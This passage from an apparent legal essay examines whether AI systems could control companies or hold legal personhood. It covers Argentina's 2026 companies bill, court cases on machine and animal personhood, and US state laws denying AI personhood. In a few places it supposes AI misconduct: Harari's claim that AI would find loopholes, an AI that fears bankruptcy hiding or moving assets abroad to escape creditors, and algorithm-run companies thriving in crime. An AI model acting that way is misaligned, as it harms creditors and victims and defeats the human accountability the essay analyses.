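Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern had found a serious danger. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that algorithms could already lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company in most countries. If he is right, a ruling for Scherer would stop only the memberless company. LoPucki also doubted that any government acting alone could ban algorithmic control. Jurisdictions compete for the fees and taxes they earn by registering companies, and a company could quickly move its registration to a place that allowed algorithmic control. Many governments would not notice a breach, because they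 don't know who controls the companies on their registers. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, where software's immunity from prison gives it the greatest advantage over human managers.

### What the Argentine bill calls an automated company

Argentina has entered this competition openly. Before the bill appeared, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, spoke of 50 million Argentines and 500 million AI agents producing for the whole world and paying taxes in Argentina, according to El Cronista. The government sent Congress the bill, a new general companies law, on 29 May 2026. El País' *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* traces the bill to an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic.

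Article 14 of the government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an automated company as one that conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human workers for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage that its systems cause.

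Article 14 attaches a label to existing types of company and does not change who may own one. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told CNA that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. An owner could probably avoid the label by giving one employee a job that the company needs every day.

The bill goes further with decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO runs its voting and spending rules as software, usually on a blockchain, a shared digital record that no single party controls. Its members hold digital tokens instead of shares. Articles 258 to 265 make the DAO a separate type of company, and its protocol (the bill's term for its technical and governance rules) may run it wholly or partly autonomously. Software must be essential to how the company is organised or governed, so a firm that only keeps its records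 on a blockchain does not qualify.

### Which roles need a human

Article 260 requires a DAO to have at least one human as its legal representative. The representatives deal with outsiders and bind the company in any act that needs human intervention. If the DAO has to register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit, which fights money laundering, one representative must also serve as the DAO's compliance officer.

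The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) adds a human promoter, who organises the company's formation and is, it says, "on the hook for its debts". The draft is weaker in two ways. Article 261 calls the promoter only "the person" who signs the founding document, whereas Article 260 says "human persons", so another company could presumably act as promoter. The promoter also has unlimited liability only for obligations incurred in forming and registering the DAO, and that liability ends once the DAO is registered and takes them over.

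The representative has little reason to supervise the software. Under Article 257, which also covers DAOs, representatives are liable only for intentional wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, or a breach of the law, the charter or the instructions of the competent company body. Suppose a protocol issues an instruction to sell a warehouse for half its value, and the representative has to sign the deed. She would probably not be liable for signing without reviewing the sale, as long as it broke no law, but she could be liable for refusing if a court treated the protocol as the competent body.

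It is less clear whether the administrators, who manage the company, must be human. Corporate lawyers told CNA that an automated company would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the text as allowing AI agents to replace humans on the board. The government's allies in the Senate later promised an amendment to put a responsible person in charge of automated companies, which suggests they did not think the original text made this requirement clear.

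| Role | Must the holder be human? |
|---|---|
| Member (owner) of a company | No, another company may be a member |
| Administrator | Disputed |
| Legal representative of a DAO | Yes |
| Compliance officer of a DAO | Yes, as one of the representatives |
| Promoter of a DAO | The draft says only "person" |

### Whether shareholders are optional

The Next Web reports that the new companies would have "human shareholders optional rather than required". The draft does not support its further claim that AI agents could own and operate a company "with no shareholders at all". Under Article 1, a company exists when one or more persons commit to contribute to it. Article 10 requires the charter to identify the members, who are either humans or legal persons. An AI agent is neither, so it could not hold shares in its own name.

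The first statement is true but unremarkable, because a company's shareholders can all be other companies, and often are today. The draft may loosen the law on a more important point, which is whether there must be a human at the end of the chain. Suppose Ana forms a company called Alfa and is its only member. Alfa then forms Beta and becomes Beta's only member, which Article 24 allows. Finally, Ana transfers her shares in Alfa to Beta. The two companies now own each other, and no human owns either. Under Argentina's current law, forming a company through such reciprocal shareholdings is void. The draft's section on relations between companies does not repeat that ban.

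Ana would still risk personal liability. Under Article 3, a court can disregard a company's separate personality if someone uses it to break the law or frustrate the rights of others. The court can then extend liability to the members, to whoever controls the company, or to anyone who in bad faith made the abuse possible. A creditor of Alfa might recover more from Ana than from Beta, which would have few assets.

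Software could also be left in control if a human held the shares for it. Articles 20 and 21 prohibit such stand-ins and make them liable without limit for the company's debts if its assets cannot cover them. These rules are stricter than anything in the Delaware town charters, but they would be hard to enforce against someone who claims to own the shares and to like the software's advice.

Ana might not need to hide anything, because Article 252 lets a simplified share company, one of the types in the bill, issue some shares with no votes and others with any number of votes. She could own 99 of Alfa's 100 shares, all without votes, and collect nearly all the profits. A second company that followed an AI system's decisions could hold the last share and all the votes, so Alfa would have a human owner with no say over the business.

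A DAO comes closest to Bayern's memberless company. Its founding document must identify the promoter and the representative, but Article 261 does not ask for a list of members, and neither the promoter nor the representative has to be a member. If the protocol is not yet running, the DAO has six months after registration to set up the required system for identifying token holders, so it might exist for a while before anybody held a token. A court could reply that a DAO is still a company and that Article 1 requires at least one person. But the general rules apply to DAOs only where they are compatible with that type of company, so the question could be argued either way.

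### Where the bill stands

Sturzenegger presented the bill to a Senate committee on 24 June 2026. He said there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The committee did not return to the bill until August. The guests at that session included the head of the financial intelligence unit, a prosecutor, several company-law professors and Kargieman (El Litoral, *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral*).

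Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, then announced the amendment on automated companies. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) quotes her as wanting "responsables físicos", meaning human ones. But the same article reports that the responsible person could be human or legal, and that the administrative body would need at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. If a legal person is enough, one automated company could supervise another, and a victim looking for somebody responsible would find a second company with no staff.

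Much of the resistance to the bill concerns issues other than AI, such as provincial control of company registers. In August, the senate of Corrientes province passed a resolution asking for changes to protect that control (Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*). Two provincial officials made the same complaint at a hearing described in El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. At that hearing, the lawyer Eduardo Favier Dubois asked senators to reject the bill and amend the existing law instead. Because of the dispute over registers, the bill could fail, or it could pass with its AI articles almost unchanged.

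At the end of September the bill was still in the Senate, but the government had meanwhile introduced parts of the reform without a vote in Congress. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026) describes a resolution by the Inspección General de Justicia, the company registry in Buenos Aires. It lets companies use an electronic address as their domicile, pursue unrelated activities and accept cryptoassets as capital. These changes remove some practical obstacles for a company with no office or staff, though they do not create automated companies or DAOs.

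### A rival bill that requires a responsible human

Marcela Pagano, a member of the lower house, has proposed her own reform in the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. It would allow automated companies and DAOs and give both limited liability, but every company would need at least one identifiable human resident of Argentina who is responsible for it. In an automated company, that person would answer for the lawful operation of its systems and for its duties to the tax authorities, workers and consumers.

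Companies would also have to identify their "real owners", the humans who hold more than 10% of the capital or votes, directly or through other companies, or who control the company by any other means. Companies could not use layers of other companies, contracts or technology to hide these owners. Article 12 treats an application as incomplete until the owners are identified. Alfa and Beta would have no such human to name, so the registry could refuse their applications.

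Pagano's sanctions work less well if the humans leave later. When the post of responsible human has been empty for 30 days, the administrators and members who allowed this become personally liable for debts that arise during the vacancy. This is a strong deterrent when a company has human members. But in Bayern's case the last member has left, and if software makes the decisions there may be no human administrator either, so there may be nobody left in the company to hold liable. A rule that dissolved the company after a fixed period without a responsible human would close this gap, provided that no agreement could change it.

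Larger automated companies would also have to insure against damage caused by their systems, and every automated company would have to keep records from which an auditor could reconstruct important decisions. The government's Article 14 requires neither the insurance nor the records.

### The dispute between Harari and Milei

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that a company without a clearly accountable human leaves a gap in responsibility that company law is supposed to prevent. An AI cannot go to prison, and he expects it to be good at finding loopholes. He also warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", drawing on Milei's own comparison with the Dutch East India Company. That company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia in its place, and ruled the region from there as a private empire.

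Milei replied on 18 June 2026 in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He argued that victims can claim a legal person's assets, so the riskier AI businesses are, the stronger the case for making them incorporate. He added that humans cheat too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the fraud at Enron. He also argued that Harari contradicted himself by saying that an AI would fear bankruptcy as a kind of death, because that fear would give it a strong reason to obey the law.

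Milei's first argument depends on how much the company owns. Take a company with assets of $10,000 that considers a deal with a 90% chance of earning $50,000 and a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm to strangers. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the expected result is

0.9 × $50,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 = −$55,000.

But the company can lose no more than it has, so its own expected result is

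0.9 × $50,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = $44,000.

It would take the deal, and if the deal caused harm, the victims would recover one cent for every dollar they lost. A company run by humans has the same financial incentive, which is why the threat of prison matters. Compulsory insurance like that in Pagano's bill would address the problem directly, whether or not an AI fears punishment.

Fear of bankruptcy could deter the AI if it were strong enough. In this example, the AI would refuse the deal only if it counted the company's failure as a loss of more than $450,000, 45 times what the company owns. An AI that feared failure that much might also hide assets from creditors or move them abroad before a court could seize them, so both men may be right about its motives. Bankruptcy might also affect the model as little as a ban from boards would affect SKAI.

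Milei had a better answer to the comparison with the Dutch East India Company. The Dutch state had given that company the power to govern territory, wage war and make treaties, and an automated company would have none of these powers. He wrote that a company "will never hold that monopoly" of power that governments have. This is also the reasoning behind human-only rules for votes and offices. Yet in the same statement he recalls an Isaac Asimov story about an election candidate who may be a robot, and asks "Why not try with the robot politician?"

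Under the bill, the company would be the legal person and the software would be something it uses, a point iProfesional makes about ChatGPT. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, but this largely doesn't apply to the bill. Milei encouraged the misunderstanding by talking about "non-human corporations". By Bayern's argument, though, the distinction may matter little in practice, because a system that controls a company can own a building through it.

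Experts interviewed for the El País article in September were harsher. Oscar Soria, who co-founded the think tank The Common Initiative, called legal personality for an autonomous AI an irresponsible and dangerous idea, and perhaps humanity's last. He too was criticizing more than the bill's text grants. Pablo Serdán, a specialist in applied AI, thought the government saw political value in presenting Argentina as a testing ground. CNA's report gives his view some support, since the president's office said no companies or investment commitments were connected to the bill, although one lawyer had received more than a dozen enquiries.

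### Doing business in other countries

Argentina has fewer than 50 million consumers, so a successful automated company would have reason to trade abroad. It could often sell software or advice over the internet without permission. But to open a branch, own a warehouse or sue a customer in another country, it would need that country to recognise it as a company.

Most countries readily recognise companies formed abroad. English courts recognise a foreign company if it validly exists under the law of the place that formed it. American courts apply the law of that place to a company's internal affairs, such as who its members are and how it makes decisions. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a state may not refuse to register a foreign LLC because its home law differs from the state's own. An Argentine company that counted as an LLC could therefore register in a state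 that would not accept its ownership rules for a local company. But the Act denies a foreign LLC any business or power that a local one could not have, which would give the state some grounds to object.

European Union law protects companies formed in any member state. In *Centros* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company merely because its Danish owners had formed it in Britain to avoid Denmark's capital requirements. An Argentine company has no such right, but it could own a subsidiary in a member state that would. The subsidiary would need whatever human directors its country required, but Alfa could be the shareholder that chose them.

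Germany has been stricter with many companies from outside the EU. If such a company has its real headquarters in Germany, courts have applied German law and treated it as a partnership, whose partners are personally liable. A company with no members could not be a partnership, so it might have no legal existence in Germany. But an AI-run company's headquarters are hard to locate, because its servers could be in one country, its representative in another and its customers in several others.

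A host state can recognise a foreign company and still restrict what the company does. Customers, neighbours and competitors can sue the company under local law, and it must pay local taxes. The state can require a human manager for a banking or insurance licence, limit foreign ownership of land, and exclude companies without human owners from public contracts. Its courts can also refuse to apply foreign law that violates local public policy. They rarely do, but a court might if the foreign law left the victim of a serious accident with nobody to claim against.

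Banks may be the largest obstacle. International standards against money laundering require a bank to look for the humans who own or control a corporate customer. If it finds none, it must identify the senior manager. A bank could not complete this check on a company with neither, and would have to turn it away. An Argentine DAO would be better placed than Bayern's memberless company because a bank might accept its registered human representative. By requiring this representative, Article 260 could therefore make it easier for software to run a company abroad, even if that person only signed documents.

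A host state's ban on automated companies from Argentina would be easy to avoid. Alfa could form an ordinary company in Uruguay, and that company would apply for registration in the host state without "Automatizada" in its name. To prevent this, the host would have to trace the chain of ownership and refuse any company with no human at the top. Under Pagano's similar proposal, foreign companies that choose her simplified registration scheme would have to name a responsible human living in Argentina and identify their real owners.

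LoPucki's argument suggests that a country acting alone would only drive such companies elsewhere, but they can move only their registration, not their customers. A small country that imposed the check might lose more in investment than it gained in protection, but few companies would give up the American or European market to avoid naming an owner.

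## Lawsuits that asked courts to treat a machine or an animal as a person

An AI system that controls a company can sue through it, but a system without a company would have to convince a court that it could sue in its own name. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim. But people have asked judges to treat a machine as an inventor or author, and an animal as a copyright owner or a prisoner entitled to release. They lost almost every time, usually because of the wording of a particular statute.

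### Standing, capacity and the word "person"

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. In US federal courts it has two parts. First, the plaintiff needs an injury that the defendant caused and that a judgment could put right, because the Constitution limits the courts to real disputes. Second, the relevant law must give the claim to that plaintiff. If a careless driver injures a dog, for example, the owner can sue for the vet's bill, but the dog has no claim of its own.

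Capacity to sue is a separate requirement. A six-year-old who inherits a house can have a good claim against someone who damages it, but she cannot conduct the case. A guardian or a "next friend" (someone who steps in for a party unable to act alone) must act for her.

Who counts as a person varies from statute to statute. The Dictionary Act, which supplies default definitions for US federal statutes, defines "person" to include companies as well as individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that "individual" means a human being unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Congress can therefore include or exclude companies by choosing between the two words, and judges don't have to discuss what a company is.

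### DABUS as an inventor

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied in many countries for patents on a food container and an emergency light beacon. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. He never asked for DABUS to own anything. In the United States, he filed a document assigning DABUS's rights as an inventor to himself.

The Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) rejected the American applications. The court, which hears US patent appeals, relied on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, and applied *Mohamad*. It also noted that the Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" but never as "itself". Thaler pointed to a section that lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, and "whoever" can include companies. The court answered that the applicant must still meet the Act's other conditions, including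 its definition of an inventor. It did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI system's help, or whether an AI system can form beliefs. The question about beliefs matters because inventors must swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor.

The UK's Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, without specifying an "individual". In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court nevertheless reached the same result from the structure of the Act. A patent may go to the inventor or to someone whose right comes from the inventor, such as an employer, "and to no other person". DABUS was not a person and had no right to pass on, and owning the machine did not give Thaler a right of his own. The judges said that the appeal did not concern whether AI-generated advances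 should be patentable or whether Parliament should widen the meaning of "inventor". They also said that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

An applicant can avoid the rule that an inventor must be human fairly easily. Thaler lost because he told the patent offices that no human had invented anything. A less candid applicant could name an employee as the inventor. The British office lacks the resources to investigate every applicant, and nobody examined whether DABUS had produced the two designs on its own. A competitor might later attack the patent by showing that the employee had invented nothing, but would need evidence from inside the company.

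An automated company with no human workers would have more difficulty avoiding the rule, because it would have nobody to name as the inventor. It could not patent anything its software devised alone, though it could own patents bought from others. Human inventorship is unusual among human-only rules because it limits how a machine-run company gets richer as well as what the company may decide. The company could still profit from its inventions by keeping them secret.

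Most other patent offices, including those of Europe and China, agree with the American and British courts, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022). An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021. Its patent office checks only the form of applications, not their substance, so the grant is weak evidence that the country's law allows a machine to be an inventor.

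### The Creativity Machine as an author

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's sole author and himself as its owner. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

The Copyright Act does not define "author", and Thaler cited a dictionary under which anything that originates something qualifies. The court held that the Act, read as a whole, requires an author to be human. Under the Act, authors own their copyright as soon as they create a work, and it normally lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years. Their widows, widowers and children can inherit rights. The Act also assumes that authors sign documents, have a nationality and can intend to produce a joint work, and it mentions machines only as tools. The judges did not treat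 any one of these features as essential. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, could be authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights.

Thaler's best counterexample was that an employer, including a corporation, can be "considered the author" of work that it hires someone to create. The court relied heavily on the word "considered". It concluded that Congress had transferred to companies the rights in works that humans created, rather than making the companies authors. A company therefore still needs a human author, much as it needs a human inventor for a patent.

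The court did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires human authors. It also refused to consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had raised it too late. The court mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, as the kind of machine that might one day respond to economic incentives, and left the question of how to treat such machines to Congress and the Copyright Office.

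On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal without giving reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The federal government had urged it to decline (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place but does not endorse it, and the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

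In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, writing prompts does not give a person enough control over the result to count as authorship. Someone who types one sentence and publishes the picture has no copyright in it, although someone who edits or arranges AI-generated images can protect that contribution. The prediction in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the human-authorship requirement will have little practical effect is therefore hasty, since it assumes that the person who used the AI system can usually be named as the author.

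### The macaque's photographs

Thaler was a human suing in his own name, so his right to be in court was never in doubt. An animal's right to sue was the main issue in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). In 2011 Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, took several pictures of himself with a camera that the wildlife photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published them in a book. The animal-rights organisation PETA sued Slater for copyright infringement on Naruto's behalf, as his "next friend".

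The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that PETA could not sue on Naruto's behalf as his "next friend". PETA had no closer relationship with him than with any other animal, and Congress had not authorised next friends for animals. The majority still considered whether Naruto had standing, reasoning that a party does not lose a claim merely because it lacks a suitable representative. One judge disagreed and would have ended the case without reaching that question.

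The court held that Naruto met the constitutional requirements for standing, because PETA's complaint alleged that he owned the photographs and had lost money through Slater's use of them. It relied on its own 2004 decision in a case that a lawyer had brought in the name of the world's whales and dolphins. In that case, the court had found nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from letting animals sue, and had compared them with companies, ships and infants, in whose names people already bring cases. The judges in *Naruto* thought the earlier decision was wrong but had to follow it.

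Naruto lost because the 2004 decision let animals sue only if Congress plainly said they could, and the Copyright Act "does not expressly authorize animals to file copyright infringement suits", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can’t claim copyright authorship*. An ordinary Act of Congress could therefore probably give an AI system a right to sue in the Ninth Circuit. Courts elsewhere need not follow that reasoning, and the judges' own doubts about it might encourage the Supreme Court to reject it.

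### Chimpanzees and elephants

Lawyers for the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, instead used habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court orders a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. Somebody else may apply on the prisoner's behalf, which suits an animal that cannot instruct a lawyer, but the prisoner has to be a person.

The organisation first applied to courts in New York on behalf of two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. Its evidence included the animals' ability to recognise themselves in mirrors, plan and communicate (Ehrett, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). An appeal court ruled that none of this enabled chimpanzees to bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for their actions. A judge of the state's highest court later agreed that the case should not proceed, but called the underlying question "a deep dilemma of ethics and policy".

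That court faced the question directly in *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (2022). The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted to move its client, an elephant named Happy, from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. The court ruled against it by five votes to two, and the majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. The majority connected rights with the capacity to bear duties, and feared that a ruling for Happy would lead to claims on behalf of pets, farm animals and laboratory animals. It thought the legislature should decide whether to give animals new rights.

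The two dissenters, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, thought courts could extend the procedure to Happy themselves. Wilson pointed out that judges had once used it to help enslaved people, and wives and children under the legal control of others, when the law denied them many rights. Those cases would have failed too if courts had required a prisoner to have full legal rights before hearing them. The majority found the comparison with enslaved people and women offensive, and replied that both groups were human beings whose rights the law had wrongly refused to recognise.

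In January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar case brought on behalf of five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. State law offers habeas corpus to a "person". The court held that an elephant is not a person, however intelligent or sociable, so the five had no standing. The court, too, left any change to the legislature.

### How much depends on the wording

The American patent ruling depended on the meaning of "individual", the British ruling on "deviser", the D.C. Circuit's on "author" and the Colorado court's on "person". Every court read the word as excluding the machine or animal, and most said that a legislature could change the law. So far, these rulings give little support to the fear that judges will open human-only rules to machines by reinterpreting them.

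New York is a partial exception to the pattern. Judges developed habeas corpus long before legislatures regulated it, and the state's statute does not define "person". The majority could have ruled for Happy without contradicting any text, as two dissenting judges wanted. The majority's reasons concerned the purpose of rights, so rewording the statute would not answer all of them.

A legislature can remove a statutory barrier by an ordinary vote. Congress could let AI systems be inventors by changing one definition, whereas only another constitutional amendment could undo Delaware's proposed ban on company voting. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for work on making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. The idea met heavy opposition and, according to Ehrett, has not returned in later resolutions. Some American states have instead forbidden their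 courts to recognise AI systems as persons.

A legislature could also weaken a human-only rule by accident. The D.C. Circuit read "author" as human partly because machines cannot own property or give valid signatures. Those two reasons would disappear if Congress let AI systems own property and sign contracts, even if the new law did not mention copyright. The Copyright Act's references to lifespans and children would remain, so the court might well reach the same result, but it would have to reconsider the question. Colorado's general definition of "person" includes individuals, companies and any "other legal entity". If the state made AI systems legal entities so that they could own property, they could become persons under many other statutes unless lawmakers excluded them from each one.

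### An AI system that files its own claim

Suppose an AI agent writes software for a firm that has promised to pay $20,000 into an account the agent controls. The firm keeps the software and doesn't pay. The agent drafts a claim for breach of contract and files it electronically in an American state court.

The agent would probably lose, although the rulings on patents and copyright would not decide this case, because contract law comes largely from judges and has no definition of "individual" to interpret. Most states have a statute on electronic transactions that treats a program making contracts as a tool of the person who uses it. The court would therefore look for the agent's operator and treat the $20,000 as a debt to that person or company. If there were no operator, the court would have to decide whether software can be owed money, and no American court has accepted that it can.

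The agent would also have trouble appearing in court. Humans may generally represent themselves, while a company normally needs a licensed lawyer. The agent is neither a human nor a lawyer. It could try to hire a lawyer, but the lawyer would want to know whether a contract with the agent was valid, which is the question in dispute.

Unlike Naruto and Happy, an AI system can state what it wants and name someone to speak for it, which would answer the objection that PETA hardly knew Naruto. A court would still have to ask whether the wish was the system's own. A developer could train or instruct a system to sue a competitor, who could then face a claimant with no money to pay legal costs. If the system ran as a thousand identical copies, the court would also have to determine which copy had made a disputed contract.

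### The argument from companies

New York courts refused to treat chimpanzees and elephants as persons because, they said, the animals cannot bear legal duties. That reasoning gives an AI system its best argument for personhood. A capable system might keep its contracts, obey court orders and pay damages out of its own account, which neither an elephant nor a human infant can do. Companies already have rights and duties of this kind without being human or conscious. If the ability to bear duties is the test, a court would need some other reason to refuse the system.

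Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) give one possible reason in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, though they favour legal personhood for some advanced future systems. They distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which exist only because the law creates them, from natural persons, such as humans, who already exist and whom the law recognises because of what they are. Other supposed examples of non-human persons fit the same scheme. When a country makes a river a legal person, the person is strictly speaking an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. When the American government sued *422 Casks of Wine* in 1828, the case settled who was entitled to the casks and gave the casks no standing.

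On this view, the comparison with companies shows that a legislature could make AI systems legal persons, but not that a court should do so without legislation. A company can sue because a statute allowed people to form it, and no comparable statute exists for AI systems. Without one, an AI system would have to argue that it resembles humans in whatever way entitles them to recognition, which is much harder than showing that it can pay its debts. Alexander and colleagues nonetheless expect the law to become incoherent if it keeps treating every future system as an object, for instance when people try to leave an inheritance to a robot companion.

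Ehrett opposes AI personhood and wants courts to treat AI systems as tools, but he thinks some jurisdictions will probably recognise it. Lawyers argue by analogy, and AI companies have far more money to spend arguing for personhood than the defenders of chimpanzees had. These companies may not need to win personhood for their software. When parents sued Character.AI in 2024 over their teenager's suicide, the company argued that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech protects "speech, not just human speakers". The trial judge was not prepared to accept at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. If a higher court did, a company could use its own rights to shield its AI system's output.

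Courts have answered the comparison with companies by pointing to the humans behind them. The *Naruto* court observed that humans form and own companies, and the New York majority called companies constructs through which humans act. Both statements are true of almost every company today, but they would not be true of two companies that owned each other and followed a program's instructions, as Argentina's bill might allow. If courts recognised such companies, they could no longer turn away an AI system on the ground that a company always has humans behind it. But a system that controlled one of those companies would have little need to seek recognition as a person itself, because the company could already sue.

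## American state laws that deny AI legal personhood

Most of the courts that refused to treat machines or animals as persons said a legislature could decide otherwise. Four American states have instead passed laws that deny AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators in eight more states have considered similar bills, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*.

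### Rivers, animals and the first three laws

The first of these laws were mainly a response to environmental and animal-rights campaigners in several countries, who had asked courts and governments to recognise rivers and animals as legal persons so that people could sue on their behalf. In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced a bill to rule this out. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that she said groups were using personhood to keep natural resources out of use, and that the farming industry had brought the issue to her. She conceded that nobody was seeking such rights in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". For her example involving machines, she claimed that robots at a proposed Texas brothel were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman, a law professor who opposes these laws, found that this and her other examples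 misdescribed the law.

The first draft of Idaho's law denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Humans are animals and companies are arguably inanimate, so the draft might have denied personhood to both. The version the governor signed on 31 March 2022 denies personhood in the state to AI, inanimate objects, "environmental elements" and all animals other than humans. A second sentence preserves the status of companies, municipalities and other entities that state law already recognised.

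North Dakota's original bill was more radical because it would also have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies. Its sponsor, Cole Christensen, told Bloomberg Law he feared that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out the state legislatures" (*Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*). Legislators replaced the ban with a definition of "person" for interpreting state statutes, which includes individuals, organisations and public bodies, but not environmental elements, AI, animals or inanimate objects.

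Utah's law is the strictest of the four. A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of eleven categories, among them AI, land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other person, so a Utah court may not treat an AI system as a human or as an entity such as a company.

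Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's bill, had heard about a river in Brazil with legal personhood and about the court case over Happy the elephant. The Utahns who testified against the bill mostly wanted to protect the Great Salt Lake, and some wanted legal personhood for it. One cited a survey in which 60% of respondents supported legal rights for nature as a way to save the lake. The bill passed without much discussion of AI.

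Later bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use the same eleven categories as Utah's law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, and three months later a state representative introduced the Washington bill against granting such rights.

### Tennessee's law and Oklahoma's bill

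The bills legislators have introduced since 2025 are mostly about AI itself. The sponsors of Tennessee's bill cited chatbots on election ballots, robot chief executives and deaths linked to companion chatbots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The state Senate approved the bill by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Governor Bill Lee signed it later in April, probably on the 23rd, the date the law firm Orrick gives. It became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April.

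Tennessee's enacted law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of every kind from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes, according to FastDemocracy's summary. The original bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, also defined "life", "natural person" and "human being", the last from fertilisation onwards. Orrick still lists all four terms, but the summary of the enacted law mentions only "person", so legislators may have dropped the others.

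North Dakota and Tennessee have changed the definition of "person" in their statutes, whereas Idaho and Utah have banned AI personhood outright, and the difference could matter in court. The AI agent that sues a firm for an unpaid $20,000 would rely mostly on contract law made by judges, so a Tennessee judge could in theory hear the claim without interpreting the word "person" in any statute. A Utah judge could not, because the ban covers courts whatever law they are applying. Tennessee's definition would still have an effect if the state let AI systems own property for some limited purpose, because it would stop them from automatically becoming persons under every other statute, as they might in Colorado.

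Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" (quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The bill does not seem to have become law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026) lists only four enacted laws, not including Oklahoma's. The legislature's annual session ends in May, so the bill presumably stalled in the Senate. A new legislature would have to start again in 2027.

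### Ohio's House Bill 469

The most detailed text is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Republican Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and deny them any form of legal personhood. It also lists specific things an AI system may not do.

Ohio's proposal would bar an AI system from marrying a human or another AI system. The comedian Stephen Colbert mocked this clause on television, and Claggett responded by showing a reporter a post about a Japanese woman who had just held a wedding with an AI boyfriend. The clause also has a practical purpose, because a spouse can often make medical or financial decisions for a partner who is unable to (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*).

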